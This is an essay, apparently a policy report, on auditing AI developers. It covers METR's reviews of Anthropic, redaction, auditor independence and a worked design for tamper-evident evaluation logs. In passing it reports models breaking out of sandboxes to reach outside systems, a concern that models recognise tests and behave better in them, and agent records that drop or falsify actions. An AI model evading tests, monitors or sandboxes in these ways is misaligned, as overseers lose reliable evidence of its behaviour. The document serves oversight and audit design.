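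A separate agreement covers METR's investigation of Anthropic's 2026 break-ins. Anthropic's staff are free to share confidential information, and the investigation lasts eight weeks with a possible extension, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. The transcripts from outside the incident period could be particularly useful, because an investigator who sees only the runs that went wrong can't tell whether the model behaved the same way unnoticed in other runs.

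### What METR took on trust

Several of METR's conclusions relied on Anthropic's statements about records that METR did not see. The last column of this table suggests what would have let METR check those statements.

| Anthropic's claim | What METR had | What would have tested the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training put little pressure on the model's reasoning (2025) | A written answer, later corrected | A list of every training task whose reward depended on the reasoning |
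| Opus 4 was not a dramatic jump from earlier models (2025) | Estimates of effective compute | Metered computer use, and the experiments behind the estimates |
| No employee had reported a breach of safety policy related to sabotage (2025) | Anthropic's statement | A numbered register of reports, with a copy outside the company |
| No surveyed employee thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher (February 2026) | The final result and the original counts | The dated original answers and the follow-up messages |
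| The unscanned training environments were no worse than the rest (February 2026) | Anthropic's description of a human check | The list of environments and the checkers' notes |
| Monitoring would probably catch misbehaviour (October 2026) | The internal risk report | The monitor's alerts and misses, with the transcripts |

Tamper-evidence would have helped most with the survey. If Anthropic had stored each answer in an append-only log, METR could have seen who changed their mind, when, and after which message. Such a log would not have prevented the mistaken answer about training pressure. Anthropic needed a better index of what it had done, both to answer that question correctly and for its first search for break-ins.

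No record could have settled METR's deepest disagreements with Anthropic. METR worried that Opus 4.6 recognised artificial tests and behaved better in them. A log of those tests would record only the better behaviour, so Anthropic would have to run new experiments to find out whether METR was right. METR also complained that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. Without such predictions, an auditor can't use a record to check Anthropic's claims.

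Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety claims because AI companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence, as scientists do. That seems right for the hardest questions, such as whether a model has hidden goals. But many of the claims in the table concern ordinary facts about what a company did, which an auditor with the right files could have checked in an afternoon.

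### Assurance levels and kinds of access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, they see more private information, examine the company as well as its models, and take less on trust. AAL-3 and AAL-4 move toward continuous checking that would still work if the company were trying to deceive its auditors.

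METR's risk report reviews up to October 2026 probably belong at AAL-1. Each took weeks or a few months and focused on a document Anthropic had written. METR asked good questions, but Anthropic chose which files to send. The October review is borderline even for AAL-1, because Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

The employee-like access is closer to AAL-2. Auditors who can search internal tools and talk to staff may find things that nobody thought to send them, and METR's work now covers Anthropic's practices as well as its models. This access is still far from AAL-3, because METR sees the records that Anthropic's systems keep and has no independent count of runs to compare them with. If someone at Anthropic deleted a set of transcripts before METR arrived, METR would probably not find out.

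Researchers also distinguish levels of access to the model itself. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read replies. *Grey-box* access adds some of what is normally hidden, such as the model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can study the model's weights and internal calculations or train it further. These levels matter a lot for testing what a model can do, but even with full white-box access, METR would not have learned about the employee survey or the failed scans. It needed documents and people for that, so access to a model and access to a company should be specified separately.

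### Reasons for secrecy, and ways around them

Developers have several reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Transcripts can also contain customers' private data, and transcripts of the break-ins can identify the victims.

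Sharing the information with auditors also creates risks, because attackers may find it easier to steal from auditors. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

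Having auditors read on site, on the developer's laptops, would address much of this concern because the files never leave the developer's systems. But the developer may be able to see which files the auditors open and guess what they suspect. For the most dangerous material, such as a transcript with workable instructions for a pathogen, a developer could have auditors read on a disconnected computer in a secure room and take out only notes that someone has checked. For some tests, protected processors could similarly release a result without the data behind it.

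Trade secrets are harder to handle because the auditor may need them to explain its conclusions. Anthropic said its November redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. This rationale is partly self-interested, since those developers are competitors, but it is also a fair safety argument if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

METR's 2025 review shows how redaction can work well. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR judged the redactions on their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected its disagreements with Anthropic. It found them justified. In February 2026, METR checked all five redactions again. It thought that one labelled "public safety" was also about Anthropic's operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted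 passage with little downside. None of the five had much influence on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

By November, most of the best evidence was redacted. METR still followed the same rules for marking and explaining redactions, but this no longer gave readers enough information to form their own view. The problem may get worse as AI does more of the research at these companies, because more of the evidence about the risk will also reveal how to build better models.

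Cotra thinks auditors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that others can judge the auditors. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict on a company, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and companies can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR's Hugging Face report left out the prompts and code that METR used for its analysis.

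When an auditor can't publish the evidence, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to its unredacted report on the day it releases the public version. If a court, a regulator or Anthropic later released the full text, readers could confirm that the auditor had not improved its reasoning since then. Anthropic could do the same with its internal risk reports. This would take almost no effort and reveal none of the redacted passages.

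### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor's right to publish does little good if the auditor is reluctant to criticise the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues flatly that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Financial auditors have to follow much stricter rules. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

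Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Both criticisms are largely fair. Six people can't closely monitor a company that searched 481 million transcripts in a single review. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that pledge doesn't give METR a right to stay.

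The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to assess. It has published plenty of criticism, including that Anthropic failed to support one of its conclusions and may have crossed a warning threshold. But it also agreed with Anthropic, in both sabotage reviews and again in October and November, that the risk was low. One would expect that agreement whether the risk really was low or the auditor was reluctant to say otherwise. Readers could tell which only by examining the evidence, much of which they can't see.

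Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a non-profit that raises money from donors. It has said that it does not take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still cannot do this work without Anthropic's cooperation, which is a kind of operational dependence. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. A consulting firm may earn far more from its other business with a developer than from an evaluation, so it would help if evaluators disclosed all their income from the companies they assess.

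Donations may not be enough if many developers need large teams of auditors all year. The usual alternative is for the company to pick and pay its own auditor, but this gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting its client. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself, so that a developer could not replace an auditor for asking to see the original survey answers.

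## The cases compared, and a worked design for an evaluation record

An auditor can examine only what someone recorded and kept, so even an auditor assigned by a regulator would need better records than most AI developers keep now. The table compares how the main cases create and protect their records.

| Case | What triggers a record | Who holds it | Alteration | Omission | Expiry | Access | Non-compliance |
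|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI test transcripts, 2026 | Each run | The developer | No outside copy to compare | No independent list of runs | The developer decides | By invitation | Mostly no rule to break |
| Trial registry | Enrolling patients | A government library | Old versions stay public | Anyone can see overdue results | Entries stay online | Public | Journals refuse the paper; fines rarely follow |
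| Trial audit trail | Each entry or change | The sponsor; hospitals keep patient files | Old values stay visible | Inspectors compare patient files | Years after the trial | Inspectors | Inspections are rare |
| Flight recorder | The flight itself | The airline, then investigators | Sensors supply the data | A rule lists the measurements | New data replace old | Accident investigators | Withholding is illegal |
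| NASA's safety reports | A person decides to write | NASA | Readers trust NASA | Limited immunity encourages reports | NASA returns the names, keeps the report | Public, without names | Voluntary |
| Certificate Transparency | Issuing a certificate | Several log operators | Signed roots expose it | Browsers reject unlogged certificates | Anyone can keep a copy | Public | Browsers drop the company |
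| EU Code of Practice | A release or serious incident | The developer; the AI Office gets reports | The AI Office holds dated versions | Five random samples per evaluation | Five or ten years | The AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| METR's reviews | A risk report or incident | Anthropic | METR compares documents and answers | Interviews and a checklist | No set period | METR, with redactions for others | Public criticism |

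The cases that handle omission best tie the record to an event that outsiders can see, such as enrolling patients or showing a certificate to a browser. For AI tests, the closest equivalent is the computing itself. Every run uses processor time, and the program that assigns processors, or the company that bills for them, usually keeps a separate record of it.

Gates have also worked better than fines. Sponsors seldom pay for missing results, but Symantec lost its place in Chrome.

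AI tests need both kinds of record that aviation uses. Software should log the runs, and people should add what they noticed and decided. People who report their own mistakes should have some protection.

### What to log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) suggests starting from the claims that someone will later want to check. An auditable claim must specify the policy it refers to, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our model is safe" specifies none of these. "In every planned run of our March hacking test, with safeguards off, the model solved less than 35% of the tasks" is a good start, but it still has to specify the records and who writes them.

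No published format contains all of the fields below. They are a selection, mostly of things whose absence caused trouble in earlier cases.

For each evaluation, a developer should log:

- A hash of the *checkpoint*, the saved copy of the model's weights. Developers test many checkpoints under one product name, so the name doesn't identify what produced a score.
- The settings, such as the limits on time and tokens and how randomly the model chose its words.
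- The full prompts. In the 2026 break-ins, the dispute over blame turned partly on prompts that had told the models they were offline.
- The tools available, and the exact time of every action.
- Network access, as measured by a program that tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's set-up files described its environments as sealed, and they were wrong.
- Which safeguards were on.
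- The versions of the test and the plan. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), testers who refine a test as they go should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
- Every run, including those that crashed or that someone cancelled, and why each one ended. Otherwise a tester can abandon a run that is going badly.
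- The scoring code. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, mention that one model, LLaMA 65B, had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same exam because testers had used different evaluation software.

For each red-team finding:

- The class of method, such as role-play or instructions hidden in a document. Developers can usually share the class safely, while the exact wording may be a working attack. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the raw logs too, with the specific attacks and the model's responses, among the records an internal auditor would want.
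- The number of independent attempts, and when the testers had planned to stop.
- How many attempts succeeded, and how harmful the results were.
- The fix, and the first version that contains it.
- The retest, again with the number of attempts. If an attack used to work 5% of the time, ten failures after the fix mean little, because the unfixed model would have passed the same retest about 60% of the time.

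For each anomaly:

- What someone observed, separate from what they think it means. Anthropic drew quite different conclusions from the same transcripts in July and September.
- How it came to light. If most reports begin with a lucky find, the monitors are probably missing a lot.
- The severity, with the date and the name of the person who rated it. Later ratings go beside the first one.
- The decision, who made it and what they knew. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the June 27 run, and a later reader needs to know what they had in front of them.
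- Any dissent. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees looked unanimous only after five of them had changed their answers.

Each anomaly report should list the numbers of the runs it concerns. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes linking approvals and waivers to the technical records in this way, so that a reader can find out what changed and who authorised it. Reports also have to be easy to file. Boeing's instructions for one form ran to more than 50 pages, and people skipped the form. An engineer should be able to submit the observation alone and leave the other fields to someone else.

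### How far existing formats get

Inspect, the UK government's testing framework, already stores much of the information in the first list. The middle column of this table comes from the field list in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*.

| Needed | What Inspect stores | What a developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name and settings | A hash of the checkpoint |
| Test and scoring code | The test's version, the scorers, the software packages, the code's version, and a flag if someone had changed the code since | The changed code itself |
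| Tools and network | Tool use, and the sandbox's type and configuration file | Measured network access |
| Safeguards | No dedicated field | Which ones were on |
| Runs | A unique ID, times, errors, retries and any limit reached | A number issued outside the testing software |
| Changes | New settings during a test, edited scores and invalidated runs, each with a time and usually an author and reason | A copy that the editor can't rewrite |

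According to AISI, Inspect writes a log even if a test fails or someone interrupts it, and retrying the test creates a new log without overwriting the old one. That makes it harder to lose a bad attempt by accident. But an auditor shouldn't rely on a log's overall status. Someone recovering a crashed log can choose to treat its unfinished runs as ones the operator stopped, and the recovered log may then have the status "success".

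Batzner and colleagues offer a shared format for publishing results and software that converts Inspect logs into it. Each run gets its own ID, so repeated or conflicting results stay visible. Nobody can edit a record once the repository has accepted it, and corrections and retractions are explicit. Few fields are required, so that old results with missing details can be included. Requiring so few fields is sensible for a public archive but too lenient for a safety test that supports a release decision.

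*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes an "audit package" for each decision, containing the policy version, the test results, the decision and hashes of every component. It argues that anyone could recompute the hashes and so would not need to trust the vendor. That goes too far, because the vendor could have left some tests out of the package.

### A second record of each run

Inspect's logs also share a weakness with most software for AI agents: the program running the agent writes the only record of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

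They also found unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It had dropped tool calls, for this or a similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs, but the saved records looked complete.

Dai and colleagues then made another program falsify its own records while protecting them with a hash chain. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The records from all 28 runs passed the hash chain check.

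Zhao proves that this is unavoidable. If an agent breaks a rule and omits that action from its signed log, the log can be identical to one from an agent that obeyed, so nobody can confirm from the log alone that an agent always followed the rule. Disproving such a claim is easier because it takes only one well-documented violation.

Both papers address the problem by adding a second writer that keeps its own record. Dai and colleagues placed a separate logging program between the agent software and the model, and another where the software acts on the computer. They compared this second record with the agent software's own, counting entries missing from the agent software's record as omissions and entries found only there as inventions. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In an earlier set of altered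 records, human readers had spotted 37% by majority vote, and the most careful AI reader had spotted 49%.

These runs lasted at most seven minutes, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted ten hours or more. The method also depends on the honesty of whoever operates the second record. Dai and colleagues checked their second record against the copies the model's provider had kept, and all 708 model calls matched. A developer that tests its own model can't do this check, because it is the provider. It needs someone else to keep the second record, or at least countersign it.

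The second record would have been useful in 2026 for another reason. In 84 of these runs, traffic could leave the sandbox only through the logging program. If Anthropic's misconfigured tests had been set up the same way, the attempts to reach outside systems would at least have appeared in a log that the model couldn't edit.

### One release, from sealed plan to audit

Suppose a developer called Larch is preparing to release a model, Larch-4. Larch and its numbers are invented. Most parts of the system described here exist, but nobody seems to have proposed or built the whole system.

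On March 1, Larch finishes a plan for 40 evaluations with 12,000 runs in total. The plan sets the danger thresholds, such as 35% on a hacking test, and the rules for stopping. Larch publishes a commitment to the plan and gives its auditor a sealed copy and the secret value, so the auditor can open the plan later without asking Larch.

Testing starts on March 3. Larch rents its processors, and the cloud provider runs the *scheduler*, the program that assigns jobs to them. Before each job starts, the scheduler issues the next number in sequence and requires a label of "planned", "exploratory" or "debugging". Larch's log has to save the number before the model receives its first prompt, so even a run that crashes after a second leaves an entry. Larch copies two rules from Beshane's prototype. If the log can't save an entry, it stops accepting new ones, and when it restarts, it rejects any file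 with a gap in the numbering.

By March 28, the scheduler has issued 12,640 numbers. Of these, 12,000 belong to completed planned runs, 412 to planned runs that crashed or were cancelled, and 228 to debugging. Each night, a university acting as a witness countersigns the log's latest Merkle root. Larch could rewrite an entry unnoticed only before that night's root went out.

On March 12, an engineer discovers that the grader for the hacking test has been rejecting correct answers that end in a space. Fixing the grader raises the score from 31% to 38%, which is above the threshold. Larch adds a correction to the log with both scores, the IDs of the affected runs, both versions of the grader and the engineer's name. The old score stays in the log. Larch could have made a fix that lowered the score through the same process, but the auditor should examine such a fix much more closely, by running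 both graders on the stored transcripts.

On March 17, a monitor reports that run 8,214 has reached a server it should not have been able to use. An engineer stops the run and files an anomaly report. One reviewer rates it low because the server is internal. Another rates it medium because agents could use the server to pass each other messages. Larch keeps both ratings. Before anyone rebuilds the server, the company's lawyer issues a *legal hold*, an order that suspends deletion. It covers the run, every run in the same type of sandbox, and the server's own logs. The hold goes into the log too, and Larch can't lift it without the auditor's agreement.

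On March 30, Larch decides to release the model with an extra safeguard against hacking. It signs a package containing the plan, the results, the correction, the open anomaly, the reviewers' disagreement and the latest root. Its largest customers have agreed not to use a model without such a package, so Larch would lose sales if it skipped this step.

The auditor arrives in June. She gets the roots from the university, because Larch could have made a new set. Then she opens the plan, confirms that each of the 12,000 planned runs has a result, and reads the transcripts behind the closest decisions. She also repeats some of the tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend at their second assurance level, AAL-2. She can do this only if Larch has kept the exact checkpoint and a working copy of each test. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit at that level would cost $1 million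 or more.

### Checking that no runs are missing

The auditor still has to find out whether Larch ran tests that it never logged. She asks the cloud provider for its billing records, draws 300 jobs at random, and looks for each one in Larch's log. If Larch left out 1% of the jobs, each draw has a 99% chance of hitting a job that is in the log. The chance that at least one of the 300 is missing from it is

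1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three for red-team results. If she finds all 300, she can be fairly confident that Larch left out less than about 1% of the jobs in the billing records.

| Share of jobs left out | Chance of catching at least one with 300 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

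A sample can expose a habit of leaving runs out, but it is likely to miss a single hidden run. If Larch had removed one job out of 12,640, a sample of 300 would have only about a 2.4% chance of including it. Whenever the provider will share the complete lists of job numbers, she should also compare them by computer, which takes seconds. The sample is still worth drawing because she can examine its 300 jobs by hand, checking whether each label fits what the job did, whether the processor time matches the length of the transcript, and whether the checkpoint is the right one.

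She also picks entries from Larch's log and looks for them in the billing records. A log entry without a matching job may record a run that never happened. Zhao recommends this two-way comparison for agents' actions, borrowing it from financial auditing, where auditors test separately whether recorded events took place and whether every event is in the record. Applying it to evaluation runs and computing bills extends Zhao's proposal.

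A missing entry doesn't prove cheating. If the provider lost an afternoon's records while moving its storage, the auditor can't tell whether Larch's log is complete for those hours. Zhao would have her call the claim "undecidable" for that period and report the lost records as a separate failing.

A determined developer could defeat the check in several ways, and mislabelling is the simplest. Suppose Larch hides 50 evaluation runs among 500,000 jobs labelled as training or data processing. If the auditor draws 300 of those jobs, she has about a 3% chance of picking any of the 50. She would do better to narrow the search to jobs that loaded a Larch-4 checkpoint and produced text without changing the weights. If 5,000 jobs fit that description, her chance returns to 95%.

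Larch could also pack ten runs into one job and log only the best one. The job numbers would still match, but the logged runs would contain fewer tokens than the model's servers generated. Inspect already counts the tokens each run uses, so the auditor can add up these counts and compare the total with the servers' output. If the servers generated 9.8 billion tokens and the logged runs total 9.1 billion, she can ask Larch about the other 0.7 billion.

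Runs on other machines are the hardest to find. Larch might have a second cloud account, or a contractor might test the model on its own computers. The EU Code already asks developers to keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, which the auditor could use to decide where to ask. But someone who secretly copied the weights would presumably leave that device out of the registry. Brundage and colleagues would give AAL-2 auditors records of the company's computing use, and expect them to catch cherry-picked results but not undisclosed "shadow" systems. For their highest level, they suggest paying whistleblowers who report computing that the company hasn't accounted for.

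The check is also only as independent as the billing records. In a developer's own data centre, one administrator might control both the scheduler and the log. Putting a separate team in charge of the scheduler would help a little, since two teams would have to cooperate to hide a run.

### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is an understandable worry because agents' transcripts can be enormous. Each time an agent acts, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far. If a log saves that whole conversation each time, a 200-step run stores the equivalent of 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages instead of 200. Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the result. This makes logs about ten times smaller on typical agent tests, according to AISI, and saves much more on longer ones.

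This rough estimate assumes that a compressed transcript takes 5 megabytes and that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Larch's 12,640 transcripts would then take 63 gigabytes and cost about $1.30 a month. Storing 481 million transcripts, the number in Anthropic's second search, would cost about $48,000 a month. A second record would add to this. Dai and colleagues kept one 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, though they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. At 2.78 times, the total would be about $180,000 a month, which is small for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts to store. The hashes alone would fit in about 15 gigabytes.

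The risk of theft is a better argument against keeping everything, because old transcripts can contain private data, attack methods and trade secrets. Larch therefore sorts its records into tiers:

| Records | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run numbers, plans, decisions, hashes and roots | Indefinitely | They are small, and auditors need them to check everything else |
| Transcripts behind a release decision, red-team findings and anomaly reports | Ten years after release, or after the last run if the model is never released | The EU Code sets ten years for descriptions and results, but only for released models |
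| All other transcripts | Two years | Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in |
| Copies of test machines and raw network traffic | One year | They are bulky, but investigators may need them to reconstruct an incident |

Only the ten-year period is based on an existing rule, and the others are judgments. Before a batch of transcripts expires, the auditor picks a random 1% to keep longer. Larch logs each routine deletion with the date and the rule that allowed it, so a later reader can tell it from a suspicious one. A legal hold overrides all these periods.

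### Deleting content but keeping its hash

Some content has to be deleted sooner. A transcript of a break-in might include hundreds of rows from a third party's customer database, and a biology test might produce instructions too dangerous to keep on an ordinary server. If Larch hashed each transcript as a single file, removing even one phone number would make the hash useless for checking the rest.

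Larch avoids this by dividing each transcript into short passages, committing to each one separately, and combining the resulting hashes in a small Merkle tree. To remove the customer data, Larch deletes those passages and their secret values but keeps their hashes. If the secret values were kept, someone could recover a phone number by testing guesses against the hash. The auditor can still verify every other passage and see where the gaps are.

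Racioppi proposes something similar for agents' logs. The log holds a commitment to each sensitive value, and the operator can reveal the value later without filling the log with personal data. It is less clear whether a leftover hash still counts as personal data under European law. Destroying the secret value strengthens the case that it doesn't, but a developer should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

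Hazardous content is different because an auditor may need to read a dangerous answer to judge whether it would have worked. Larch could encrypt the answer, store it on a disconnected machine, and split the key with a government AI institute so that neither could decrypt it alone. Larch would delete the answer only when no current safety decision depended on it.

A right to delete also gives a developer an excuse to remove something embarrassing by calling it personal data. Larch's auditor therefore reads each passage before Larch deletes it, except for routine expiry, and signs a short description of what it contained and why Larch removed it. Once the passage and its secret value are gone, nobody can use the hash to find out what was there. The description may be the only evidence left, so Larch shouldn't write it.
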